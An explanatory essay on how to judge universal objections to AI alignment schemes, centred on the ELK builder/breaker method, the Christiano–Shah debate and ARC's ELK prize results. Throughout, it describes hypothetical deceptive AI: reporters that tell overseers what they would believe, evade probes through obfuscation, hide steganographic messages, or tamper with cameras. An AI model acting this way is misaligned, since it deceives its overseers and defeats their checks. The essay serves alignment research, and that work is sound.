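# Telling deep universal objections to AI alignment schemes from vague ones

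## Two ways an objection can fit every alignment scheme

In AI safety research, a universal objection is one that a critic can raise against every proposed method for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some universal objections describe a real obstacle that all the proposals share. Others fit every proposal only because they are worded too vaguely for any proposal or experiment to contradict them. The two kinds can sound much alike in conversation, and confusing them causes problems for researchers.

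An alignment scheme is a proposed way of building or training an AI system so that it does what its developers intend. In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers working on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) try to train a model to report what it knows, including things its overseers cannot see for themselves.

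### Builders and breakers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes its research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a scheme. The breaker then tries to describe a counterexample, which is a situation, consistent with what is known, in which the scheme produces bad behaviour. The builder may reply that the situation is implausible, and may ask for more detail to show that it contradicts itself. If that reply succeeds, the breaker has to find another counterexample; otherwise, the builder has to find another scheme.

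The running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers sequences of actions far too complicated for people to follow, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video people like. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce an equally pleasing video. The AI must still, in some sense, know about the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video.

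So the builder adds a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions about what the rest of it knows. People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it will still answer honestly in hard ones. The breaker then describes a reporter that has instead learned to work out what a person watching the video would conclude, and to give that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the human simulator and the honest one the direct translator. As long as the human trainers make no mistakes, the two give identical answers on every training case, so nothing in the data favours the honest one. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool the people watching, which is when an honest answer matters most.

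In the ELK report, the breaker starts by trying to defeat a whole category of training strategies at once, and asks the builder for details only if that proves difficult. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, says that a good counterexample should rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The essay also treats the game as cooperative, with both players trying to work out which proposals could work. The breaker mainly guards against accepting a plan that will fail, and the builder against discarding one that would have succeeded.

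So an objection isn't flawed just because it applies to every scheme. A breaker who defeated every existing scheme with a single counterexample would have helped the field. When a universal objection is flawed, it is for another reason, which is easier to see with an example about locks.

### Two remarks about locks

Suppose someone shopping for a bicycle lock asks a friend for advice, and the friend answers, "A determined thief will get in."

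The friend is right, or near enough. *Grinder-resistant locks* (Kesteven, 2025) tests six locks for a magazine that Cycling UK (2025) publishes. Kesteven concedes that any of them will fail given enough time and enough cutting discs. He allowed himself five minutes on each with a portable angle grinder. He cut through one lock quickly. Another, from Abus, was between 25 and 30 per cent of the way through on one side when his time ran out, and he reckoned that cutting both sides would take 40 minutes. A third, from Kryptonite, wore away disc after disc and was cut 10 per cent of the way through on one side. The friend's remark is equally true of all three locks, so it can't help a buyer choose between them.

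Kesteven started from the same gloomy premise but told his readers something useful, because he specified a tool and a time. Sold Secure, which certifies locks, does this systematically. Its grades reflect how long a product withstands specified tools and common theft techniques, and insurers often ask for a particular grade.

The word "determined" is another weakness in the friend's remark. If a thief gives up after five minutes, the friend can always reply that the thief was not determined enough. The remark is therefore unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it.

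Suppose the friend instead says, "All these locks open with the same key." This also fits every lock in the shop, but the buyer can test it by trying one lock's key in another, and may find that it is wrong. If it is right, the buyer knows to look for a lock with its own key rather than one with thicker steel.

Something very similar happened with voting machines. *Princeton CITP's "Hotel Minibar" Keys Open Diebold Voting Machines*, a September 2006 blog post from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, is about the door protecting the memory card on which one Diebold model stores votes. Chris Tengi, a technical staff member, noticed that the code on the machine's key matched the code on a key he had at home from an old job. He brought his key in the next day and it opened the door. To check that this wasn't a fluke, the researchers bought several more from an office-furniture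 key shop, and those opened the door too. The key was a stock part, common in office furniture, jukeboxes and hotel minibars. According to a security blog at the University of Washington, a single physical key opens all of Diebold's touch-screen voting machines.

The objection that a determined attacker can rig any election would also have applied to all those machines, but an election official could not have acted on it. The complaint about the key took a day to check and made the remedy clear.

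Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Tengi's old key was almost certain to turn if Diebold had used a stock lock and very unlikely to turn if the company had commissioned its own, so the ratio was large and the turn of the key was strong evidence of a stock lock. When the ratio is close to 1, the observation is about as probable under either hypothesis and provides almost no evidence. Any test of the claim that a sufficiently determined thief will get in has a ratio close to 1.

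### The same contrast in alignment

A short post on the web forum LessWrong dismissed the ELK report as "ELK shaving", a pun on "yak shaving", which means doing one small chore after another before getting to the job you meant to do. The post complained that a hundred pages of elaborate scheming didn't address the core worry that "if AI is sufficiently smart, it can do absolutely whatever".

"Sufficiently smart" makes this objection impossible to refute, as "determined" did in the thief example. If a system stays within its constraints, the objector can say it was not yet smart enough, and if it breaks out, that it was. The objection applies to human feedback, debate, ELK and schemes that nobody has thought of yet, so accepting it doesn't help a researcher decide which scheme to work on or what to change in it. *LessWrong's Fully general counterargument*, an entry in the forum's glossary,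 names this pattern and defines it as an argument that a person can use to discount any conclusion they dislike.

The remark may well still be true of some possible AI. But the post also raises a much better objection, almost in passing. If developers ask a model whether it is telling the truth, why should they trust its answer any more than they trusted the model to begin with? This objection is specific and can be made exact. It is close to the worry about the human simulator.

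Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the model's environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes stand for the model's decisions and its reward. Developers can observe some of the variables, while others are latent, or hidden from them. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Whether the sun was shining is latent because no instrument recorded it. An answer counts as honest if no other value of the variable is more probable given what the model has observed and its own picture of the world. It counts as truthful if it is correct, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

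During training, an evaluator (a person or a mechanism) rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. The main theorem assumes that the evaluator never errs on the training cases but does err on some case outside them. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, which means roughly that any model able to earn the best possible reward throughout training is as acceptable an outcome as any other. Under these conditions, training may produce a model that reports what the evaluator would believe rather than one that reports its own beliefs, because both models score perfectly in training and nothing else in the strategy favors one over the other.

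If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern that a model can learn, then a model that reproduces those mistakes earns more reward than an honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this case every robustly capable model will be dishonest.

This is a same-key objection. It applies to every training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour, including strategies not yet invented, and anyone who doubts it can check the proof. The theorem also implies an escape condition, meaning a property that would exempt a scheme from the objection: the training strategy must have some reason to prefer the honest model to its equally successful rival. The paper suggests looking for that reason inside the model, using interpretability methods (techniques for reading a model's internal workings) to supply part of the feedback. Having an evaluator who is right about everything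 would be another escape condition, but nobody has one.

The impossibility result shows that such training *may* go wrong, but not how likely that is. It also assumes that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, which may not hold for very advanced systems. A builder who will accept good odds of success can carry on, and now knows what the odds depend on. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training (2026)* describes a scheme that seems to rely on such odds. It trains a language model under many grades of oversight, with the grade included in the input, so that developers can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. Whether that works depends on how models generalise beyond their training. Experiments can provide evidence about this, but not about whether a sufficiently smart AI can do anything at all.

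A deep universal objection describes a real obstacle that the schemes share and what would overcome it. A vague one fits every scheme because it is too unspecific for any scheme or result to contradict. Rough wording alone does not make an objection vague, and Christiano and colleagues let a breaker speak loosely if the details can follow on request. Precise wording does not make an objection deep either, since the friend in the lock shop could have been perfectly clear about the key and still mistaken.

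### What it costs to confuse them

Someone who mistakes a vague objection for a deep one will drop schemes that would have worked. A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* thought that the builder and breaker game encourages this mistake. The breaker points out that a model might come to represent its own feedback process and aim at good feedback for its own sake. Researchers then conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) is hopeless, instead of asking which training conditions make a model do this and which do not. If this happens often enough, the commenter warned, research ends up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The essay's author replied that the rules already let the builder defend a scheme by distinguishing between these conditions, so the fault must lie with players who treat every counterexample as a knockdown argument. This reply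 describes the rules fairly but is less reassuring about the players, who were the main subject of the commenter's complaint.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a deep objection as pessimism. A developer who is told that a model may learn to say whatever its overseers would believe, and who treats this as the same kind of objection as "it can do absolutely whatever", will probably go on improving the training labels. Christiano and colleagues worked through that approach on paper. They had the person operating the vault supply the labels, since an operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss. Then they gave the operator AI assistants to widen human understanding. Each improvement defeated the previous bad reporter, but each time the breaker could describe a new one that simulated the better-informed human and still left out whatever that human could not grasp. A developer who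 did this with real models could spend a great deal of money on data and keep the flaw, while the model did well on every test that people can check.

Researchers disagree about what a critic must supply to be taken seriously. Some think the critic must describe a concrete failure, a story of how the scheme leads to a bad outcome, and be able to add detail on request. Others think a well-founded general principle can rule out a scheme before anyone has found the step at which it fails. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to people who say their work in AI will destroy the world. The paper rests on a third view, that an objection must make predictions that could turn out false.

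## The view that an objection must describe a concrete failure

Paul Christiano, first author on the ELK report, thinks that a critic of an alignment scheme should be able to tell a story about how it fails. He adopted this view before that report, to organise his own work. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes how he thinks of an algorithm that might produce a safe AI, then tries to think of a plausible story in which the algorithm goes badly wrong. When he finds one, he goes back to looking for an algorithm.

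The stories have to end with an egregiously misaligned AI, which Christiano defines as one that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story of this kind. The algorithm also has to be competitive, meaning that training with it can't cost much more than training without the safety measures. He put the chance of finding such an algorithm at 25 to 50 per cent.

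This standard is demanding because one plausible story of failure rules an algorithm out, even if the story is unlikely. Christiano chose it partly because he doesn't want safety to depend on facts that nobody yet knows, such as how neural networks will change as they grow. It also saves time, since thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, and a researcher can do it with very simple imaginary cases.

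### Adding detail until the story breaks

One of Christiano's examples is ordinary human feedback. In his story, which is close to the one about the diamond vault, an AI quietly takes control of the cameras and shows people a pleasing fiction. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. The story doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world, and that is enough to make him look for another algorithm.

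He can check the story by making it more specific. For example, the AI might be designing a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that people can't recognise, and sends an email that looks harmless but enlists an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. With each added detail, somebody may notice that the story is inconsistent.

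One of Christiano's stories did fail in this way. It was an objection to imitative generalisation, a proposal to search only for models of the world that a person can understand, with help from AI assistants if necessary. The person should then be able to use the chosen model both to predict what a camera will show and to work out whether anyone has tampered with the camera. In the story, the best model is a simulation of atoms, including those in the computer that stores the video. The person can easily predict every frame by reading the video off the simulated computer, without learning how the atoms relate to anything people care about. Adding that information would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search leaves it out.

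But a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself, so the story was impossible and didn't refute imitative generalisation. Christiano then found a version without this flaw. An AI has to reason about parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts might still be more fine-grained than human ones, or alien to us. A person would then have the same trouble connecting them to familiar things. After more thought, he decided that this could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

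A reader in the comments thought there was another gap, and asked whether people would notice that they couldn't use the model to predict the things they cared about and send the AI back to find a better one. The reader could ask this reasonable question because the story has steps. Nobody can ask a similar question about the claim that a smart enough AI can do anything.

Christiano accepts strange stories like this one because he thinks completely realistic stories are extremely hard to tell. If a story contradicts some clear assumption about reality, he may adopt that assumption openly and reject every story that violates it. Even an objection that fails can therefore be useful, because researchers learn from it what their scheme assumes about the world.

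Knowing when to stop adding detail is harder. A computer scientist who claims that an algorithm runs slowly on a certain graph (a network of points and lines) can write out every point and line if anyone doubts it. Nobody can give every detail of a story about the world. Christiano thinks that in practice this is usually a difference of degree, since computer scientists very rarely write out the whole graph either. Rohin Shah, who wrote about the post for an alignment research newsletter, was less sure how to apply the method.

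### A story that fits every algorithm

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Shah said he liked the general approach and asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to send him back to looking for algorithms. Christiano answered that his bar for a failure story is pretty low, because he treats one as plausible until someone proves it implausible.

In a separate comment, Shah described a difficulty with this. His central worry about AI was that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns, or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. He thought he could raise this worry in every round, whatever the algorithm. He still thought that algorithms gradually reduce the problem by giving developers more and more control, and he didn't conclude that they were all hopeless.

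Christiano replied that the worry didn't have "quite the type signature" he was looking for. In programming, a type signature states what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. Christiano wanted an account of how something bad happens, but Shah had described a permanent condition of AI development without saying what bad outcome it would lead to.

It is easy to add a bad outcome to an objection. Christiano's example is "Your algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened", which he calls the trivial story. He considers it much the same to say that developers can't control what a model thinks, so in some new situation it decides to kill them. He still starts from the trivial story and tries to find out whether it is plausible, by which he means that there is a plausible way to fill in all the details.

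He usually starts a failure story by describing the model that training produced. The model has to behave well on the training data but also, plausibly, kill people in situations unlike the training data. He then looks for reasons the story is wrong. If another model would do even better in training, or if training would find it more easily, the developers would end up with a different model from the one in the story. If he finds no such problem, he asks how the model is thinking and why that leads it to kill anyone.

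Sometimes the details contradict each other and he backtracks. At other times he becomes convinced that someone could fill in the rest, and he looks for a new algorithm or assumption. He will sometimes accept an argument that the details exist, such as an argument that a big enough model could certainly carry out some computation the story requires.

Shah had an argument of roughly this kind. He assumed an agent that can take a wide range of actions, so that it isn't safe merely because it can't do much. Developers try to constrain how such an agent thinks without making it useless. However careful they are, there will be plausible circumstances that they failed to consider, and they won't have tested their constraints there. Giving them AI assistance doesn't change this, because people with assistants still have limits. Shah therefore thought that a story of this form was always available:

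1. Developers train a model M to do a task X, using an algorithm A.
2. When they designed A, they failed to consider a circumstance C.
3. M learns a heuristic H, or rule of thumb, that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C.
4. C happens in the real world, and the model's failure does real damage.

Shah admitted that he usually couldn't say what M, X, A, C and H were in a way that would work against a person with AI assistance, who could presumably think of anything he could. He also didn't claim that the story was probable. But Christiano had asked only for plausibility, and Shah thought there was surely some way to fill in the letters that was consistent with everything anyone knew about the world. He compared this to human thinking, which is competent only in particular domains. People had to learn to think in new ways about protein folding, and again when COVID-19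 arrived, and a person teleported to a universe with different physics would die at once. He couldn't tell what made Christiano reject this story but accept the usual ones.

Shah was right about the rule as Christiano had stated it. Another comment on the post helps to explain what is missing, because it puts the method into logical notation. The researcher wants to establish that

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

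In words, there is some scheme x that is safe in every plausible world y. Nobody can check all the worlds at once, so the researcher keeps a short list. She picks a scheme and looks for a world in which it is unsafe. If no such world exists, she is done. If she finds one, she adds it to the list, looks for a scheme that is safe in every world on the list, and repeats the search. Computer scientists use the same loop to generate programs automatically.

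The loop needs a particular world each time, because the researcher has to check her next scheme against it. Shah's template doesn't provide one. C stands for whatever the developers overlooked, so she has nothing to add to the list. If they think of a circumstance and deal with it, C just stands for a different one. What the template asserts is

∀x ∃y ¬P(x, y)

or, in words, that every scheme is unsafe in some plausible world. This is the exact negation of what the researcher is trying to establish. So Christiano's remark about type signatures had more to it than fussiness about endings. He had asked for a counterexample, and Shah had given him a claim that the whole search must fail.

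That claim may be true, and it is a better objection than "it can do absolutely whatever" because Shah said what would defeat it. One way is to build an agent with so few possible actions that it can't do anything unsafe. Another is to prove that the constraints won't misfire in any circumstances, which Shah thought was close to impossible. But the template doesn't help a builder choose between two schemes that lack both of these properties, as almost every ambitious scheme does.

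A single world that defeated every scheme would be much more useful to a builder. In the same notation this is

∃y ∀x ¬P(x, y)

Only the order of the quantifiers has changed, but now everyone can study one definite situation. Christiano does not reject universal objections as such. If his search for an algorithm fails, he hopes to find situations like this one, which he calls hard cases and describes as simple situations in which egregious misalignment feels inevitable. When he has plenty of failure stories and no new algorithms, he tries to combine the stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible. He counts this as a second way for his work to succeed, since it might show what any working scheme would have to assume.

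A commenter called Ofer proposed an objection to the many schemes that use helper models to build or check other models. Suppose any model capable enough to be a competitive helper is too complex for researchers to rule out egregious misalignment without other helpers. Then at some point such a scheme will train a dangerous helper with nothing in place to catch it. Ofer compared this with evolution, which doesn't seem to have produced a creature both useful enough and simple enough anywhere between the first mammal and humans. The comparison is loose, as Ofer partly conceded, because evolution wasn't selecting for such a creature. But a builder trying to answer the objection knows exactly what to look for, a helper that is both competitive and simple enough to check without other helpers.

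Shah and Christiano ended up with fairly similar views. Christiano said that the template was basically where he starts, but that he would then want to know what it is about H and C that causes the model to kill anyone. He agreed that this takes discretion, since trivial stories are certainly plausible and a researcher has to use judgement in deciding to go beyond them. Nor can a researcher demand every detail, because a model may have a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and nobody can fill them in one by one. His compromise is to push for more detail on any part of a story, but only a limited number of times. If the story still holds up, he has to admit that it seems plausible enough.

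Shah answered that he couldn't replicate this part. He didn't feel able to use the method himself, though he wasn't calling it a bad one and didn't think they disagreed. This is a weakness in a rule for settling arguments, because two careful researchers could stop asking at different points and reach opposite verdicts on the same story without breaking the rule.

### The rules of the ELK report

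The ELK report, which came out later in 2021, leaves somewhat less to one person's judgement. It gives the two jobs to two players and lists what the breaker has to show. Christiano and colleagues divide each round into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which is an imagined world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should ideally produce in that world.
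4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. This can mean asking for more details and finding an inconsistency in them, or arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

A builder who loses the argument can often revise the description of the good reporter before looking for a new strategy. Having the builder give this description limits the breaker, who can't win a round simply by describing a world so confusing that nobody could say what an honest reporter would do there. Christiano and colleagues focus on worlds where this is clear and leave murkier ones for later.

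To win, the breaker has to show that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better. First, the breaker must show that the model understood the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one, "the diamond is still in the room" is plainly false. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, the answer is much less clear, and the breaker should pick another case. Third, the breaker must show that the model knew its answer was wrong. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

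These conditions exclude many complaints that would otherwise apply to every scheme. For example, a model will make mistakes and some questions have no clear answer, but neither fact counts against a strategy for getting a model to report what it knows.

The test case doesn't have to be likely or even realistic, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible. But the bad reporter must be something that training could plausibly produce. Christiano and colleagues set aside a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it outputs "banana", because they expect that realistic versions of the standard techniques for discouraging needlessly odd solutions would deal with it.

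The researchers compare a loosely stated counterexample to an informal proof. The players can usually see who will win without being fully precise, so a breaker can leave out details, as a mathematician does when she expects she could formalise the proof if asked. If nobody can make a counterexample precise, the researchers take this as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too much.

### One round at the vault

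The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases. To produce them, the developers put a weak AI in charge of the vault. It sometimes tries to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that people always notice, so they can label every case correctly.

In the breaker's test case, the predictor (the part of the model that forecasts the video) and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show direct dependencies between them. The predictor's net has nodes for the AI's actions, the earlier and later parts of the video, and a great many things that happen in between, which might be anything from the presence of the diamond to the voltage on a wire. Given the actions and the earlier video, the predictor computes the probabilities of everything else, including the later video. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because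 a robber will have tampered with the camera, some of the in-between nodes must represent the tampering.

The builder now describes the good reporter, the direct translator. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the people's net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a separate node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human descriptions fits, and answers accordingly. The apparent failure of the robbery on the video does not affect its answer.

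The breaker's bad reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions, the earlier video and the predicted later video from the predictor, and does the rest of its reasoning in the human Bayes net. When a robbery leaves no visible trace, it answers that the diamond is safe.

This meets all the breaker's conditions. The model understands the question, because it can predict how people use the words "diamond" and "in the room". The answer is wrong, because the diamond is gone. And the model had worked out that there would be a fake, which is why it predicted a convincing picture of a diamond.

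The builder can still object that real neural networks don't reason with tidy Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real model would be much messier. But they think it would plausibly reason in something like this way about some things, some of the time, and a strategy meant for the worst case has to work when it does. They also see no reason why messiness would make a reporter more honest, though it might let a method work on larger models before it fails. As a deliberately crude illustration, they suggest that a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work for a messy model with up to a trillion.

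The builder also can't argue that training would favour the direct translator, since the two reporters do equally well on the easy cases. The breaker hasn't shown that training will produce the human simulator, but these rules require only that it could.

The builder has lost but has learned a lot about what to try next. The human simulator has to contain a complete copy of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. So the builder can penalise complicated reporters, hoping that the direct translator is simpler. The breaker responds by making the predictor's net larger. The dictionary may then have to grow, but the copy of human reasoning stays the same size, so the dishonest human simulator eventually becomes the simpler reporter.

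The builder can penalise slow reporters instead. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the direct translator may be able to reuse that work, while the human simulator has to infer what happened from the video. Christiano and colleagues found this idea harder to defeat. Their counterexample works if the reasoning that the simulator has to imitate during training is not too difficult. They couldn't rule out that a cleverly designed training set would make the direct translator faster than the simulator, and left this question for further research.

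Both proposals depend on details in the breaker's story, such as what the human simulator has to contain and how much work it has to do. If the breaker had said only that the model might lie, the builder would not have known what to penalise.

### Worries that nobody can yet fill in

A rule like this can also screen out objections that are true. The most serious danger may be one that nobody can describe in detail yet, and describing it may be the hardest part of the research. Researchers who work only on failures they can describe might then fix them all and still miss the most serious one. They might also become more confident, because each fix would remove a known problem.

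Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a worry that could be of this kind. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's capabilities suddenly become general and its alignment fails to keep up. He thinks this would probably break many of the properties that had kept the system safe, and that current research neglects the problem. A breaker who raised this worry under the ELK rules would have to say what the model had learned and why a particular scheme no longer worked on it. The idea of a sharp left turn doesn't include those details, but Soares could be right about the danger and still be unable to supply them.

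Christiano's own work offers some evidence that a worry can be sound long before anyone has worked it out in detail. He had spent years on iterated amplification, in which people and AI assistants answer a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. Shah recalled people saying early on that this might not work for translation if the people involved knew only one of the two languages. Breaking up the question doesn't help when the knowledge comes from a huge quantity of text that none of them can read. Christiano remembered discussing this example at a workshop in about 2016, when he thought the learning might take place inside the amplification process itself. He didn't decide until early 2018 that the approach needed more fundamental extra ingredients, partly because he had moved to more applied work. Even in 2021 he didn't think anyone had written up very clean arguments against the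 approach.

So anyone who strictly demanded a finished story would have rejected a good objection for at least five years. But the translation worry was never vague in the way that "it can do absolutely whatever" is. It specified a task and the people who would fail at it, and a researcher could start working on it the same day. The example shows that breakers deserve patience when their details are incomplete, but not that they can do without details.

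*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* considers a breaker who vaguely senses that a whole plan is doomed but can find only small technical faults in it. Those faults are worth knowing about even if the feeling is mistaken. If it is right, the breaker can go on finding faults in one proposal after another. The essay calls this a fine type of progress, even if slow, but it is reassuring only if researchers have plenty of time.

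Christiano would likely reply that his rule leaves more room for hunches than it seems to. A story can start out trivial and gain detail gradually, and a general obstacle is welcome once it explains several particular failures. He complains that the sharp left turn doesn't seem to have been reached in this way. He says existing schemes fail for more basic reasons, which researchers can already describe. He knows of no scheme that survives all the concrete stories and then fails for a reason that only the phrase "sharp left turn" captures. He accepts that a good argument that schemes will fail would be a problem for his method if it allowed no concrete story of the failure, and he says he would very much like to see such an argument.

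This is a good reason for a researcher to spend her time on failures she can describe. It is a weaker reason to think a scheme is safe once she runs out of them, because there may be a failure story that nobody has thought of. On paper, Christiano hopes for at most a persuasive case for safety rather than a proof, backed by years of researchers looking for a way the algorithm could fail and finding none. He thinks experiments could still reveal unanticipated failures. If researchers ever reach an algorithm they can't break, he says, the game "kind of flips around", and they should start looking for a good explanation of why no failure story is possible.

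## How a few counterexamples covered most of 197 proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded the year before, invited the public to play the builder for ELK. It offered prizes for training strategies that its published counterexamples didn't defeat. ARC received 197 proposals, and a few objections covered most of them.

### The rules and the results

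*Prizes for ELK proposals*, an announcement from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered $5,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample published so far, even if ARC could break it with a new one. ARC would pay up to $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered, if the proposal looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

ARC also listed nine features of the world that seem to make the problem especially hard. In such a world, the model's picture of reality is far larger than a human's, and translating between the two takes a vast amount of computation, much more than imitating a human does. The model can sometimes predict what people will believe about a question before it works out the answer. Some tampering looks innocent to people, and no later experiment reveals it. Entrants had to show that their strategy worked in a world with all nine features, or argue that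 some of the features were impossible or contradicted one another. So ARC was trying to describe one of Christiano's hard cases, a single specific situation that every scheme had to address.

The announcement also warned entrants about "get what you train for", a very general move that breakers use. If developers train a model to minimise some penalty, the breaker imagines a model that deliberately works out how to minimise exactly that penalty. A breaker can try this on any training strategy, but ARC said an entrant could answer it by giving a reason why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the strategy works even if it does.

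Some counterexamples came from proposals that people had made before the contest. One was to install extra cameras that the model isn't asked to predict and show their footage to the people who label the training data. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the breaker describes a reporter that works out where the extra cameras are, predicts their footage too, and answers as a person who had seen all the footage would. ARC claimed only that this was possible, and left it to the builder to show that it wasn't.

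In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people and shared $70,000 among eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *ELK prize results* reports the final figures of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, and nobody won $50,000. ARC grouped about 90 per cent of the entries into families by the counterexamples that defeat them.

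Most of the entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC admitted it had underestimated how much they would converge. This makes the 90 per cent figure less impressive than it sounds. The entrants had presumably read the same report, which discussed many of these ideas, so their proposals weren't 197 independent tests of ARC's objections.

### The random seed

Some entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answer in any two situations that produce the same video, even if the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The direct translator gives different answers in that case, so developers could reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

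A dishonest reporter can earn this reward in three steps:

1. It works out what a person watching the video would think might be happening. Suppose the person would put the chance of an invisible theft at 10 per cent.
2. It converts the predictor's internal state into an arbitrary number from 1 to 100, much as a computer game uses a "seed" to generate a random-looking map.
3. If the number is 10 or less, it reports a theft. Otherwise it reports that the diamond is safe.

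Its answers now differ between situations that look the same on video, but it reports a theft just as often when the diamond is safe as when it is gone. It also does well in training, because people label only the cases they are sure about, and those cases have only one answer to pick.

The counterexample assumes that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. Producing an arbitrary number adds little computation, so the dishonest reporter is still simpler and faster than the honest one. This defeats every proposal that rewards variety or sensitivity for its own sake. To avoid the counterexample, a proposal would have to reward answers for varying with what really happened, even though the trainers can't see what that was. Because the breaker needed only the published list of counterexamples, the Alignment Research Center gave the best of these entries honourable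 mentions rather than prizes.

### The scrambled human simulator

Other entrants tried to detect the human simulator from its internals. The simulator has to contain a copy of how people reason, so developers could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). For example, the second model might predict how unsure people would feel about a question. If it succeeds, the developers penalise the reporter.

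The breaker responds with a human simulator whose workings are scrambled. Many cryptographers think it is possible to rewrite a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from running it, which they call indistinguishability obfuscation. A human simulator rewritten this way would give the same answers, but the second model could get nothing useful from its activations. ARC added that much simpler scrambling would defeat the actual proposals.

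Training would produce something this contrived because the developers penalise every human simulator that the second model can read. That favours the ones it can't read, which is another case of "get what you train for".

This counterexample assumes that a human simulator needs so many fewer computing resources than a direct translator that it still needs fewer with the scrambling added. ARC's nine features allow this because they put no limit on the difference. It also assumes that unscrambling is harder than learning to predict people from scratch, since otherwise the second model could just unscramble. Under these assumptions, the counterexample defeats the whole family, along with two proposals to penalise any reporter that developers could easily convert to work with many different predictors.

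To survive, a proposal would need a way to find the human model despite scrambling. One possibility is to watch the reporter's workings form during training instead of inspecting the trained reporter. ARC's researchers have since taken up a version of this idea.

### Messages hidden in the answers

In the next proposal, which ARC credited to more people than any other, developers pass the reporter's answers to a second AI and reward the reporter if the answers help with some task. The aim is to discourage a random-seed reporter, whose answers vary but aren't much use to anyone. The task was usually to guess the predictor's activations, though some entrants wanted the second AI to predict later observations, tamper with the sensors or defend them. The second AI should have limited computing power because the random-seed answers may contain information about the predictor's state, which a weaker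 AI might be unable to decode.

The breaker first points to the wording. "The diamond is still in the room" and "The room still contains the diamond" mean the same to a person, but a reporter could use one to stand for 0 and the other for 1. It could also encode bits in its yes-or-no answers to questions that people are unsure about. Over many answers, it could tell the second AI a great deal about the predictor's state while telling people only what they would have believed anyway. Hiding a message inside an innocent one like this is called steganography. ARC thought that these channels were essentially always available, so a proposal that failed because of them earned at most an honourable mention.

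Entrants had two main ways of closing the channels. They removed the information in the reporter's wording, for example by limiting the reporter to a few fixed answers. They also required its answers to be consistent with one another, so that it couldn't make up each one separately.

To get past both restrictions, the reporter has to hide its message in a complete and consistent story about the world. In ARC's simplest example, the reporter invents details about the dark side of the moon and uses them as a code. It can do this because nothing people know about the vault constrains those details. Developers can prevent this by not asking about the moon. But if people think someone may have tampered with the camera, the video is consistent with many possibilities for the vault itself, including whether there was any tampering. The reporter can then choose among those possibilities to suit its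 message.

ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently. It had to assume that a reporter could in some cases, which it called "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world". ARC therefore gave prizes to the proposals that had forced the breaker to make this assumption. Defending a proposal even under this assumption would require showing that the consistency checks make the code require too much computation, or that they leave too little freedom to carry a message.

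### What the prizes paid for

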